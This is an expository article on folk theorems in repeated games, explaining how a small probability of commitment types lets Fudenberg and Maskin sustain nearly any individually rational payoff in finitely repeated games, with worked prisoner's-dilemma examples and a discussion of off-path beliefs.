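# Folk theorems with small uncertainty about types, and the problem of choosing the types

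## Repeated games, folk theorems and uncertainty about the other player

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can see what everyone did before. Players can therefore respond to each other's past moves, and the fear of retaliation can hold them to arrangements they would break if they met only once. A folk theorem is a mathematical result that nearly every outcome can arise in some equilibrium, provided it leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on him. An equilibrium is a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. Folk theorems got their name because game theorists commonly used the first version before anyone published it.

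The classical folk theorems require a game with no known end. When players know which period is the last, the threats that sustain an outcome can fail one after another, starting from the end. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that slight uncertainty about the other player's type is enough to sustain nearly all of these outcomes again, provided the modeller can choose the possible types. This choice is also the result's weakness, because the outcome sustained depends on which types the modeller chooses.

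### The stage game

The stage game is the one-shot game that the players repeat. One example is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012). Both players choose simultaneously, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
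| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 6 instead of 5 if she cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. If the game is played once, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, that is, the only pair of plans in which each is a best reply to the other.

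A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the four outcomes. If both players cooperate in half the rounds, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other half, player 1 averages 5.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. If they take turns defecting while the other cooperates, each averages 3. A payoff of 6 for both players is not feasible because no mixture produces it.

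A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold him when he responds as well as possible. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *p*. Player 1's best reply is to defect, which earns him 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*. She minimizes this by never cooperating, which leaves him with 1. The game is symmetric, so her minimax value is also 1. As Manea (2016) points out in his lecture notes *Repeated Games*, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than his minimax value on average, because a player who knows the others' plans can play a best reply in every period.

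An individually rational payoff is a feasible payoff that gives every player more than his minimax value, which here is 1. The pairs (5, 5), (3, 3) and (5.5, 2.5) all qualify, but (6, 0) does not. The set is large and includes very unequal payoffs. For example, player 1 can average almost 5.8 while player 2 averages only slightly more than 1.

### Patient players and no last period

Now suppose the players repeat the stage game forever. A player's discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient he is. A payoff one period away counts δ times as much as the same payoff today. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average on the same scale as the stage game's payoffs.

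Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. A player who follows this strategy averages 5. One who defects first gets 6 once and 1 in every later period, for an average of 6(1 − δ) + δ, or 6 − 5δ. Following the strategy is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/5, so the players need little patience.

The same threat can support unequal bargains. If a public coin toss decides each period whether both players cooperate or only player 2 does, the average payoffs are 5.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. When only player 2 is meant to cooperate, she can comply, getting 0 now and an expected 2.5 in each later period, or defect and get 1 now and in every later period. Complying is worth 2.5δ on average and defecting is worth 1, so she complies if δ is at least 0.4. Her threshold is the same when both are meant to cooperate, and player 1, who gains more from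 the bargain, needs less patience.

The folk theorem generalises these sums. For every individually rational payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with that average payoff, if the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, which Fudenberg and Maskin restate, the players follow an agreed plan until someone departs from it, after which the others hold him at his minimax value for ever. The theorem shows only what can happen, and permanent defection remains an equilibrium too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for any fraction between 0 and 1, some Nash equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction of periods.

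There is a gap in this, because a threat should deter a player only if the others would carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma they would. Defecting is the best reply to defecting, so player 2 loses nothing by punishing, and the punishment holds player 1 to his minimax value. In other games, punishing hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with two moves, C and D. If both play C, each gets 1, and if both play D, each gets −1. If only one plays D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Playing D holds the opponent to 0, his minimax value, but if he plays his best response, C, the punisher gets −2 every period and needs some other reason to continue.

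A Nash equilibrium can still rest on such a threat, because nobody has to carry it out as long as everybody obeys. Game theorists rule this out by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans are best replies to each other after every possible history, including those the plans would never produce. One way to meet this requirement is to threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on. This works if players don't discount future payoffs, because each punishment can last longer than the one before. It fails in the example when players do discount, because each punishment must be harsher than the last and payoffs far in the future count too little to make it so.

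Fudenberg and Maskin found a simpler arrangement for two players. After any departure, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed plan. A departure during the punishment restarts it. Suppose the plan in the C and D game is to average 0.5 each, with both playing C three quarters of the time and both playing D otherwise. A player can gain at most 1 by departing, when he plays C in a period meant for D and gets 0 instead of −1. One period of mutual D lowers his payoff by 1.5, since he gets −1 instead of an average of 0.5. Playing C during the punishment also gains him 1, but the restarted punishment lowers his payoff by another 1.5. A single period of punishment is therefore enough for any δ above 2/3.

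With three or more players, the punishers may need a reward after punishing, and in some games they can't be rewarded without rewarding the offender equally. An example is a game in which three players each get 1 when all of them choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each player's minimax value is 0, but Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4. They prove the folk theorem for three or more players by assuming that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

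### How cooperation unravels from a known last period

Suppose instead that both players know the prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten periods, and that each simply adds up his payoffs.

In period 10 there is no future left to threaten anyone with. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, so both defect, no matter how they have behaved until then. In period 9 both can foresee this. Nothing they do now will change period 10, which leaves only the current payoff to consider, and they defect again. In period 8 they can foresee periods 9 and 10, and the same reasoning applies. It runs back to period 1, and each player ends with 10 instead of the 50 that steady cooperation would have earned. A thousand periods would not help. Game theorists call this argument backward induction, and the collapse it describes is backward unravelling. (The argument leans on the stage game having a single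 equilibrium. Where there are several, players can use the choice among them as a late reward or punishment, and even a finite game may support a good deal.)

In experiments with long games of fixed length, however, people commonly cooperate until close to the end. For that reason, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) called the theoretical result "disturbing" in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

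The trouble may lie in what the unravelling argument assumes the players know. Each must be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. Each must also stay sure despite contrary evidence, so that after nine periods of unbroken cooperation, player 1 still has to expect player 2 to defect in the tenth (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The length of the game has to be common knowledge too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of periods lets a Nash equilibrium approximate any individually rational outcome. Unravelling can therefore fail if players have doubts about the game's length or about each other. Doubt about the other player is what matters here.

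### Types, priors and beliefs

Uncertainty about the other player's payoffs was hard to model. If player 1 does not know what player 2 wants, his choice depends on his guess about her payoffs, his guess about her guess about his payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by supposing that a lottery before play determines what each player is like, that each player learns only his own result, and that everyone knows the odds.

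The result of the lottery is the player's type, a full description of what he wants, can do and believes. The type space is the list of possible types with their beliefs, and the prior is the probability of each type before play. For example, player 1 might be an ordinary player with probability 0.99 and a player who can only play tit for tat with probability 0.01. Tit for tat means cooperating in the first period and then copying the opponent's previous action.

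The normal type, which Fudenberg and Maskin call "sane", is a player whose payoffs are those of the stage game. The tit-for-tat player is a commitment type, also called "crazy", "behavioural" or "irrational", because he follows one fixed plan whatever the stage payoffs are. A payoff type maximises the sum of his stage payoffs, but those payoffs may be unusual. Weinstein and Yildiz describe a player who gets 1 whenever he cooperates and 0 whenever he defects, and who therefore always cooperates. Changing a player's stage payoffs alone is not enough to make him play tit for tat, because tit for tat requires him to act differently in the same stage game depending on what happened in the previous period. The total probability of all types other than the normal one is written ε, and it is 0.01 in the example.

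Players revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they observe each other's actions. Suppose the normal type of player 1 would cooperate in the first period with probability 1/2, while the tit-for-tat type is certain to cooperate. If player 2 sees him cooperate, her probability that he is the tit-for-tat type rises from 0.01 to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 1/2), which is just under 0.02. If she sees him defect, it drops to zero. If the normal type were also certain to cooperate, her probability would stay at 0.01 after she saw him cooperate. A normal player can therefore keep his opponent uncertain about his type for as long as he likes, but only by behaving like the other type.

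The equilibrium concept for such games is sequential equilibrium, from Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Sequential Equilibria*. It consists of strategies and beliefs such that, at every point, each player's plan for the rest of the game is best for him given what he believes there and how the others will play. As long as play follows the equilibrium, beliefs come from Bayes' rule. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after a move that has probability zero in equilibrium. For example, suppose both types of player 1 are able to defect but are certain to cooperate in equilibrium. If player 2 sees a defection, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Her belief at that point is called an off-path belief, and the model has to specify it.

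The off-path belief must be the limit of beliefs computed from strategies in which every move has positive probability, as Kreps and Ramey (1987) describe in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*. If the normal type defects by mistake once in *m* periods and the tit-for-tat type once in *m*² periods, a defection becomes stronger evidence of the normal type as *m* grows, and in the limit player 2 is certain that she faces him. Other error rates would justify other beliefs, so the modeller often has some choice. There is no choice if the tit-for-tat type cannot make the move, because then only the normal type can have made it.

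### A small chance of tit for tat

Kreps and colleagues put one such doubt into the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Player 2 is normal, and everyone knows it. Player 1 is normal too, except that with a small probability ε he can only play tit for tat. In every sequential equilibrium of this game, the number of periods in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on ε and the stage payoffs but not on the length of the game. This is because a normal player 1 who defects just after player 2 has cooperated reveals that he is normal. The unravelling argument then applies to the remaining periods, and he gets 1 in each. While many periods remain, he does better to imitate tit for tat, and player 2 does better to cooperate with him. With the payoffs above and ε at 1 per cent, by their formula the normal player 1 imitates tit for tat with certainty whenever more than 352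 periods remain, however long the game is. They warn that their bounds are loose, so the true endgame may be much shorter. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model on experimental subjects and reported that it appears to predict behaviour well.

This result depends on the choice of tit for tat. If the unusual player always cooperates instead, the doubt has no effect, because player 2's best reply to him is to defect every time. A normal player 1 then gains nothing by imitating him, and cooperation unravels as before. Kreps and colleagues also tried a milder oddity, a player who prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone. If only one player might be like this, both still defect throughout. If either might be, long cooperation becomes possible, but the game also has equilibria without it. Each of these models gives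 the same small probability ε to a different unusual player, and the normal players, who make up nearly all of the prior, behave differently in each. This raises the question of what else normal players could be led to do if the unusual player followed some other plan.

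## How a small chance of a committed opponent supports cooperation

Fudenberg and Maskin answered this question with two results for finite games. The simpler one, Theorem 3, covers outcomes that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how it works.

### What Theorem 3 states

Start with a stage game for *n* players and one of its Nash equilibria. Pick a target, which is a feasible payoff for each player above what that player gets in the Nash equilibrium. Pick a number ε above zero, however small. There is then a minimum length such that, for every number of periods above it, there exists a game of incomplete information with two properties. Each player has the normal payoffs with probability 1 − ε, and the game has a sequential equilibrium in which every player's average payoff is within ε of the target. (The same ε serves as the chance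 that a player is unusual and as the permitted error in the payoffs.)

The proof fixes the target and ε first, then the length, then the game, and finally the equilibrium. In the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games, by contrast, the game is given and the proof only has to find an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that their theorem asserts "the existence of a game as well as of an equilibrium", which leaves them free to choose the form of the incomplete information. They start with an outcome and choose a list of unusual types that produces it, rather than starting with the list and asking how normal players would respond. Benoît and Krishna (1996) point out, when they restate the result in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, that a different outcome may require a different list.

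In the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium gives each player 1, which is also the minimax value, so Theorem 3 covers every individually rational payoff. This isn't true of every game. In the earlier example with moves C and D, where both players lose 1 if both play D, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play C, which gives each of them the highest payoff in the game. Theorem 3 covers only payoffs above the Nash equilibrium's, so it doesn't apply to an average of 0.5 each. Reaching that average takes punishments harsher than Nash play.

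### The commitment type

Each player is normal with probability 1 − ε and a commitment type with probability ε, independently of the others. The commitment type plays his part of the target until anyone departs from it, and then plays his Nash action until the game ends. If the target is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, he cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. He is less forgiving than tit for tat, which goes back to cooperating as soon as the opponent does. Either player may be a commitment type here, whereas in the model of Kreps and colleagues only one player might be a tit-for-tat type.

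In the equilibrium, both types of every player stick to the target until near the end, so an early departure has probability zero. Fudenberg and Maskin choose the off-path belief that a player who departs early is certainly normal. This is the natural belief, since the commitment type never departs first. It also makes little difference, because both types play the Nash action after a departure, and the best reply is the same against either type. Repeating a Nash equilibrium of the stage game for all the remaining periods is always an equilibrium of the remaining game. Some stage games allow other continuations, and in those Fudenberg and Maskin select this one. In the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction rules out any other continuation.

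Normal players would carry out the punishment by themselves, but the possibility of a commitment type gives them a reason to keep a clean record. In the ordinary ten-period prisoner's dilemma, players can expect only defection from then on, whether they have always cooperated or have just defected. If the opponent might be a commitment type, players have a chance of cooperation right up to the last period, but only if they have never defected. Benoît and Krishna treat finite folk theorems in general this way. They split the game into a long first part and an endgame, and show that nearly any outcome is possible in the first part if payoffs in the endgame can differ enough to deter players from deviating earlier.

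### The two bounds

The proof compares the most a normal player can get by departing with the least he can get by conforming. Suppose nobody has departed yet and ν periods remain, including the current one. For a given player, let *v* be the target payoff, *y* the Nash payoff, and *b* and *w* the best and worst payoffs in the stage game.

- Departing yields at most *b* + (ν − 1)*y*.
- Conforming yields at least εⁿ⁻¹ν*v* + (1 − εⁿ⁻¹)(*w* + (ν − 1)*y*).

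In the first bound, the player gets the best stage payoff once, then everyone switches to Nash play and he gets *y* in each of the other ν − 1 periods.

For the second, suppose he plays his part until someone else departs and plays his Nash action after that. If all *n* − 1 other players are commitment types, nobody ever departs, and he gets *v* in all ν periods. This has prior probability εⁿ⁻¹, and a history without departures can't have lowered it, since commitment types would have produced exactly that history. If at least one of the others is normal, that player may depart at any time. In the worst case the departure is immediate, and he gets *w* now and *y* afterwards. A later departure would give him some periods at *v* first.

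Both bounds contain (ν − 1)*y*. The first adds a fixed amount to this, while the second adds an amount that grows by εⁿ⁻¹(*v* − *y*) each period, so conforming must be better when enough periods remain. This holds whatever the other normal players intend to do, so a player doesn't need to trust them and relies only on the small chance that they are committed. Fudenberg and Maskin don't describe play in the last stretch, where too few periods remain for the bounds to show that conforming is better. They only need an equilibrium to exist there, because a stretch of fixed length has less and less effect on the average payoff as the game gets longer.

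### Mutual cooperation in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1, the best stage payoff is 6, the worst is 0, the Nash payoff is 1 and the target is 5. Departing yields at most 6 + (ν − 1), or ν + 5. Conforming yields at least 5εν + (1 − ε)(ν − 1). The second is larger when

ν > (6 − ε)/(4ε).

Fifteen periods are enough if ε is 0.1, 150 if it is 0.01, and 1,500 if it is 0.001. When ε is 0.01 and 150 periods are left, conforming yields at least 155.01 and departing at most 155. With 149 left, these bounds are 153.97 and 154, so they no longer guarantee that conforming is better.

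In a game of 1,000 periods with ε at 0.01, just over 98 per cent of pairs consist of two normal players, who cooperate in each of the first 851 periods. In the last 149 periods, each can secure 1 per period by defecting, so his average over the whole game is at least 4.4. Theorem 3 requires an average within 0.01 of the target, and 59,600 periods are enough to achieve this.

All these lengths are sufficient, but the true requirement may be much lower. Against a normal opponent, the bounds combine events that can't occur together. A player gets 6 from departing only if she cooperates in the current period, and 0 from conforming only if she defects in it, but the players move at the same time, so her current move is the same in both cases. The worst she can do is cooperate now and defect in the next period. Defecting now then yields 6 and 1, while conforming yields 5 and 0, which is 2 less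 in total. Against a commitment type, conforming gains 4ν − 5. With ε at 0.01, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss once 51 periods remain, a third of the first figure.

### The same doubt with another commitment type

In the next example, the stage game, the normal players and ε = 0.01 stay the same, and only the commitment type changes. Before each period, a public coin toss decides whether both players should cooperate or player 1 should defect while player 2 cooperates. Each player's commitment type follows this arrangement until either player breaks it, after which that type defects forever. The average payoffs are 5.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2.

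With these targets the condition becomes ν > (6 − ε)/((*v* − 1)ε). Player 1, who has more to lose, conforms when at least 134 periods remain. Player 2 needs at least 400, so both conform while at least 400 periods remain. These bounds average over the coin tosses. A tighter calculation has to allow for a normal player 1 who keeps the favourable periods and cheats the first time the coin requires him to cooperate. Against him, player 2 loses at most 3 on average by conforming, so 200 remaining periods are enough.

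The normal players have the same payoffs in both games. With the first commitment type they share equally, and with the second, player 2 lets player 1 exploit her in half of the periods. Only defection can follow a departure, and the comparison of bounds holds whatever the opponent plans. Every sequential equilibrium of the first game therefore has both players cooperating while at least 150 periods remain, and every sequential equilibrium of the second has them following the coin while at least 400 remain. The choice of commitment type thus determines how the normal players behave, even though only one player in a hundred is committed.

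More lopsided bargains require more periods. For an agreement that gives player 2 an average payoff of only 1.1, just above her payoff from defection, the same formula gives 5,990 periods.

### What the players learn about each other

The players learn nothing about each other's type for most of such a game. In the 1,000-period example, both types cooperate in each of the first 851 periods, so neither the players nor an outside observer can tell the types apart during that time, and each player still gives the other a 1 per cent chance of being a commitment type at the end of it. Kreps and colleagues derive the same result for tit for tat, where the probability that player 2 assigns to facing that type stays at its original value until the endgame.

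The types separate in the endgame. A short game can show this because its equilibrium can be worked out by hand. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts ten periods, ε is 0.01, and the commitment type cooperates until someone defects. One sequential equilibrium has the following beliefs and behaviour as long as nobody has defected.

| Period | Chance that the opponent is a commitment type | Chance that the opponent cooperates |
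|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1% | 100% |
| 6 | 1% | 25% |
| 7 | 4% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 25% |
| 9 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% |

From period 6 a normal player sometimes defects, so a player who still cooperates looks more likely to be committed. By period 10 the probability that such a player is committed has risen from 1 to 25 per cent, and only committed players cooperate.

In period 9, a normal player is willing to cooperate or defect because both give him an expected total of 6 over the last two periods. If he defects, he gets 6 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, which averages 5, and then gets 1 in period 10. If he cooperates, he averages 4 in period 9 and then defects in period 10, which is worth 2.25 on average if his opponent cooperated in period 9 and 1 if she did not, or 2 overall. In period 5, cooperating is worth 11.25 and defecting 11, so he cooperates for certain. Over the ten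 periods he expects 31.25, about three times what constant defection would bring.

Lengths of 51 or 150 periods guarantee early cooperation in every sequential equilibrium, but the ten-period game has other equilibria, including one in which normal players defect from the start. If player 2 expects a normal player 1 to do this, cooperating in period 1 lowers her payoff by 1 with probability 0.99. If he turns out to be committed, she can cooperate through period 9 and defect in period 10, earning 51 instead of the 15 she would get by defecting at once. That gain of 36 has a probability of 0.01, so she defects because the expected gain of 0.36 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.99.

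Cooperation can arise even when neither player seriously doubts that the other is normal. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which it is almost certain that player 1 is normal and that player 2 knows it, but player 1 isn't sure that she knows. He still plays tit for tat until near the end, hoping to deceive her. She isn't deceived but acts as if she were, because the pretence benefits her too. The result also holds when he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Cooperation survives as long as the players don't have common knowledge that player 1 is normal.

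### A small ε and a long game

The table below lists the sufficient lengths given by the two bounds. The last column assumes a three-player game with the same best, worst, target and Nash payoffs.

| ε | Mutual cooperation | Averages of 5.5 and 2.5 | Mutual cooperation, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 40 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 400 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,500,000 |

In the column for mutual cooperation between two players, ε times the length is 1.5 in every row. A player is unlikely to meet a commitment type, but the amount at stake if he does grows with the length of the game. With 150 periods left, conforming gains 595 against a commitment type. A 1 per cent chance of that gain is worth about 6, which is as much as the bounds allow a normal opponent to take away. The doubt is tiny for a single period, but over a game long enough to guarantee cooperation it is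 worth as much as the temptation to defect, so describing the result as a tiny doubt with a huge effect is a little misleading.

Whether a small ε affects play also depends on the length of the game. If ε stays at 0.01 and the game gets longer, the average payoff approaches 5. If the length stays fixed and ε goes to zero, defecting from the first period becomes an equilibrium once ε times the length is below about a quarter. Cooperative equilibria like the one in the ten-period example can survive at much lower values of ε. A belief that starts lower takes longer to build up, but two extra periods are enough to make up for an ε five times smaller. In a game of fixed length, there are too few periods for this once ε is small enough, and the normal players defect throughout, as they would if ε were zero.

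Additional players make the bounds much worse. The bound on conforming includes a gain only from the case in which all the other players are commitment types, since a single normal player among them might deviate immediately. If ε is 0.01, the probability of that case is 1 in 100 with two players, 1 in 10,000 with three and 1 in a million with four. With four players, the sufficient length is 1.5 million periods. Theorem 3 holds for any number of players, but it is of little use for games of realistic length when the group is large.

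## How the construction reaches every individually rational payoff

The only threat in Theorem 3 is a switch to Nash play, which a player would welcome if the target gave him less than his Nash payoff. Such targets require a harsher punishment, but players have little reason to carry it out when the game is about to end. Fudenberg and Maskin cover these targets for two players in Theorem 4, their main result.

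### A target worse than mutual defection

Add a third action, P (for punish), to the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives a player's own payoff from each of his actions.

| Own action | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D | Opponent plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| **D** | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| **P** | −1 | −1 | −3 |

D is still the best action whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, with a payoff of 1 each. But the minimax value drops from 1 to −2, because a player whose opponent always plays P can get at most −2, by playing D. If both players play P, each gets −3.

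Payoffs between −2 and 1 are now individually rational, although they are worse than Nash play. Suppose the target is an average of 0 for each player. A public draw before each period determines whether both play C, with probability 3/8, or both play P, with probability 5/8. Each player gets 5 when both play C and −3 when both play P, so the average is 3/8 × 5 − 5/8 × 3 = 0.

Two players who know each other to be normal would never do this in a game of fixed length. By the unravelling argument, they would defect in every period and get 1 each. A small doubt can change this, by Theorem 4. For any ε above zero and any long enough game, there are unusual types with total probability ε for each player, and a sequential equilibrium in which both players' average payoffs are within ε of 0. Doubt about the opponent made normal players better off in the earlier examples, but here it makes both of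 them worse off.

### The three phases

In an infinitely repeated game, the mutual punishment described earlier would support this target. Both players would respond to any departure by playing P for a fixed number of periods, β. If the last period is known, this arrangement unravels, because neither player will play P in that period, when D yields 1 more.

All the earlier threats would be credible if something made the players complete a punishment that starts shortly before the end. Fudenberg and Maskin use the commitment types only for this purpose, and divide the game into three phases.

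The first phase takes up nearly all of the game. During it, both types of each player follow the public draw and punish any departure from it with β periods of mutual P, as they would in the infinite game.

The next β periods are a transition, just long enough to finish a punishment that began after a departure in the last period of the first phase. Players continue what they were doing, either following the draw or completing a punishment. A departure during the transition doesn't start a new punishment, and the other player carries on as if it hadn't happened, but both players remember who departed.

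The last α periods are the endgame. If nobody departed during the transition, everyone plays D until the end. If only player 1 departed, player 2's commitment type plays P in every remaining period, while a normal player 2 plays D. The same rule applies with the players exchanged. Play within the endgame doesn't change this, and neither do departures in the first phase, because the players have already punished them.

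Only commitment types punish in the endgame. A normal player would lose 2 per period by playing P against an opponent who defects, and no later reward would make up for the loss. A commitment type plays P because it is part of his plan. A normal player tempted to deviate during the transition therefore has to weigh a small, certain gain against a small chance of a very long punishment.

In equilibrium, nobody deviates, and both types of each player take the same action in every period, including the last. The players therefore learn nothing about each other's types, whereas in the examples for Theorem 3 they learn something when the types separate near the end. After a hundred thousand periods, each player still gives the other a 1 per cent chance of being a commitment type, and an outside observer could not tell the types apart from their play either.

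### How long the punishment and the endgame must be

Fudenberg and Maskin set the minimax value to zero, so in the example we add 2 to every payoff. The best stage payoff *b* is then 8, the Nash payoff *y* is 3, the target *v* is 2, and the mutual punishment payoff *x* is −1.

The construction sets β to at least *b*/*v* for both players. Here *b*/*v* is 8/2, so four periods are enough. A player who departs from the draw in the first phase gets at most 8 immediately and then −1 in each of four periods, for a total of at most 4. By conforming, he would expect 2 in each of those five periods, or 10. A player doesn't gain by departing during a punishment either. The opponent is playing P, so the departing player can get at most 0 instead of −1, but the restarted punishment replaces at least one later period worth 2 with one worth −1.

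The length of the endgame follows from a comparison at the start of the transition:

- Conforming yields at least β*x* + α*y*, or −4 + 3α.
- Departing yields at most β*b* + (1 − ε)α*y*, or 32 + 3(1 − ε)α.

In the second bound, the player gets the best stage payoff in every period of the transition. In the endgame he gets his Nash payoff if his opponent is normal and 0, his minimax value, if she is a commitment type. Conforming is better when

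α > β(*b* − *x*)/(ε*y*).

When ε is 0.01, the right-hand side is 4 × 9/0.03, or 1,200, so an endgame of 1,201 periods is enough. A player who conforms then gets at least 3,599, while one who deviates gets at most 3,598.97.

Neither condition depends on the length of the game, because a departure in the first phase affects only the next β periods and a departure in the transition affects only the endgame. If the game gets longer, all the additional periods therefore belong to the first phase, where the players' payoffs average to the target.

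On the original scale, the players average 0 before the endgame and get 1 in each endgame period, so their average over the whole game is α divided by the total number of periods. The table shows how long the game must be for this average to be within ε of the target.

| ε | Length of the endgame | Length of the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,210 |
| 0.01 | 1,201 | 120,100 |
| 0.001 | 12,001 | 12,001,000 |

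When ε is ten times smaller, the whole game must be about a hundred times longer, because the endgame takes ten times as many periods and must take up a tenth of its previous share of the game.

These lengths are far greater than the example needs. The bounds are calculated as if a departing player could gain 8 in every period of the transition, but in this game no departure gains more than 1, which is the gain from playing D instead of C against C, or D instead of P against P. One period of mutual punishment lowers a player's payoff by 3 compared with the target, so β can be 1. The transition then lasts one period, and the endgame only has to outweigh a gain of 1. At ε = 0.01 the endgame takes 34 periods instead of 1,201, and a game of 3,400 periods brings the average within 0.01 of the target.

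### A gap when both players have departed

A sequential equilibrium must also give each player a best plan after histories that should never occur. One such history is a transition in which both players deviate. In Fudenberg and Maskin's text and accompanying table, the commitment type then plays his Nash action throughout the endgame. This appears to be a slip, because it removes a threat the proof relies on.

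Suppose β is 4 and player 2 departs in the first period of the transition. Player 1 is supposed to carry on with the plan for the other three periods. In the equilibrium, he is now certain that she is a commitment type, for a reason given below. She will play D in the endgame whether only she departed or both of them did, so he does not lower his later payoff by departing too. He also gains 1 in each of the three periods, so carrying on is not his best plan.

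The simplest repair is for the commitment type to punish whenever his opponent departed, whether or not he departed himself. By departing, player 1 would then gain at most 3 during the transition and lose 3 in each of the 1,201 periods of the endgame. He is certain of being punished, whereas a player who departs first thinks punishment has a probability of only 1 per cent, so an endgame long enough to deter the first departure is more than long enough to deter the second. With this change, Fudenberg and Maskin's claim that the same α covers both cases is correct, and the rest of their argument still holds.

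### What a departure leads the opponent to believe

Because both types always conform in equilibrium, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a player should believe after a departure, so Fudenberg and Maskin choose these off-path beliefs. After a departure in the first phase, the opponent's belief stays at ε. After a departure in the transition, the opponent becomes certain that the player who departed is a commitment type. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the opposite belief, that a player who departs must be normal.

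When a player breaks the plan, her opponent concludes that she is committed to it. This inference seems odd, but the threat in the endgame depends on it, because the threat only works on players who think their opponent might be a commitment type. If player 2 could prove that she was normal by departing from the plan in the first phase, player 1 would have nothing to fear from her in the endgame. He would stop playing P once the transition began, and the punishments would unravel from there.

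The belief after a departure in the transition also keeps the endgame simple. If player 2 departs and player 1 does not, he expects her to play D until the end whatever he does. He has no reason to play P in the hope that she will take him for a commitment type, so he plays D too.

Fudenberg and Maskin point out that their theorem is false if players believe that anyone who departs is certainly normal. They don't give an example, but the earlier game with only the moves C and D is one. Its target payoff of 0.5 each is below the Nash payoff of 1 that each player gets when both play C.

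Suppose player 2 departs in the first period, and player 1 concludes that she is normal. If he is normal too, he can now depart from his own commitment type's plan. She then concludes that he is normal, and by backward induction both play C until the end. He can therefore secure an average close to 1, so he won't accept a continuation that gives him noticeably less. No outcome of the stage game gives him more than 1, and he gets 1 only when both play C, which gives her 1 as well. Her departure has therefore raised her average from 0.5 to nearly 1, unless he is a commitment type. Even if a commitment type could hold her to −2, the worst payoff in the game, in every period, a 1 per cent chance of meeting one would still leave her with about 0.97 in expectation, so no plan for the commitment type can keep her at the target.

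### Kreps's objection

David Kreps, a co-author of the tit-for-tat model, objected that this choice of beliefs might make the equilibrium unstable by a criterion of Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Roughly, an equilibrium meets the criterion if it survives when players may choose any strategy by mistake with some small probability, whatever the relative sizes of those probabilities. A commitment type prefers his plan to anything else, so it is natural to expect more departures by normal players. Fudenberg and Maskin reply that this is not strictly true of their games as specified, but they concede that in some of the games with mistakes, a departure would not make the opponent think it more likely that she faces a commitment type.

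For example, suppose a normal player departs by mistake once in 10,000 periods and a commitment type once in a million. If ε is 0.01, then by Bayes' rule a player who has just departed is a commitment type with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But the construction requires the opponent to be certain that this player is a commitment type.

Fudenberg and Maskin respond by changing the commitment type so that, in each period of the transition, he follows his plan with probability slightly below 1 and takes every other action with some small probability. Normal players still never depart, so any departure in the transition must come from a commitment type, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that the proof needs. If the commitment type departs with probability 0.001 in each of four periods, a given player departs in about one game in 25,000. The expected payoffs hardly change, and conforming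 is still best.

This answers Kreps on the transition. Fudenberg and Maskin no longer have to choose the belief, but it now depends on their choosing a commitment type who makes mistakes in exactly the right periods and a normal type who makes none. Their claim that the new version has no events of probability zero is slightly too strong, because departures in the first phase still have probability zero, and there too the opponent must not conclude that the departing player is normal. Letting the commitment type make mistakes in that phase as well seems to solve this, since a player who departed would then look committed and her opponent would have more reason to fear her in the endgame.

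### When Nash play already gives the minimax value

The published proof assumes that the stage game has a Nash equilibrium that gives both players more than their minimax values. The endgame depends on the difference between the equilibrium and minimax payoffs, which a commitment type takes away as punishment. As *y* approaches zero in the formula for α, the required length of the endgame grows without bound.

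The ordinary prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, but Theorem 3 covers every individually rational payoff in that game. Together, the two published proofs leave out only games in which every Nash equilibrium gives one player his minimax value and the other player more than his.

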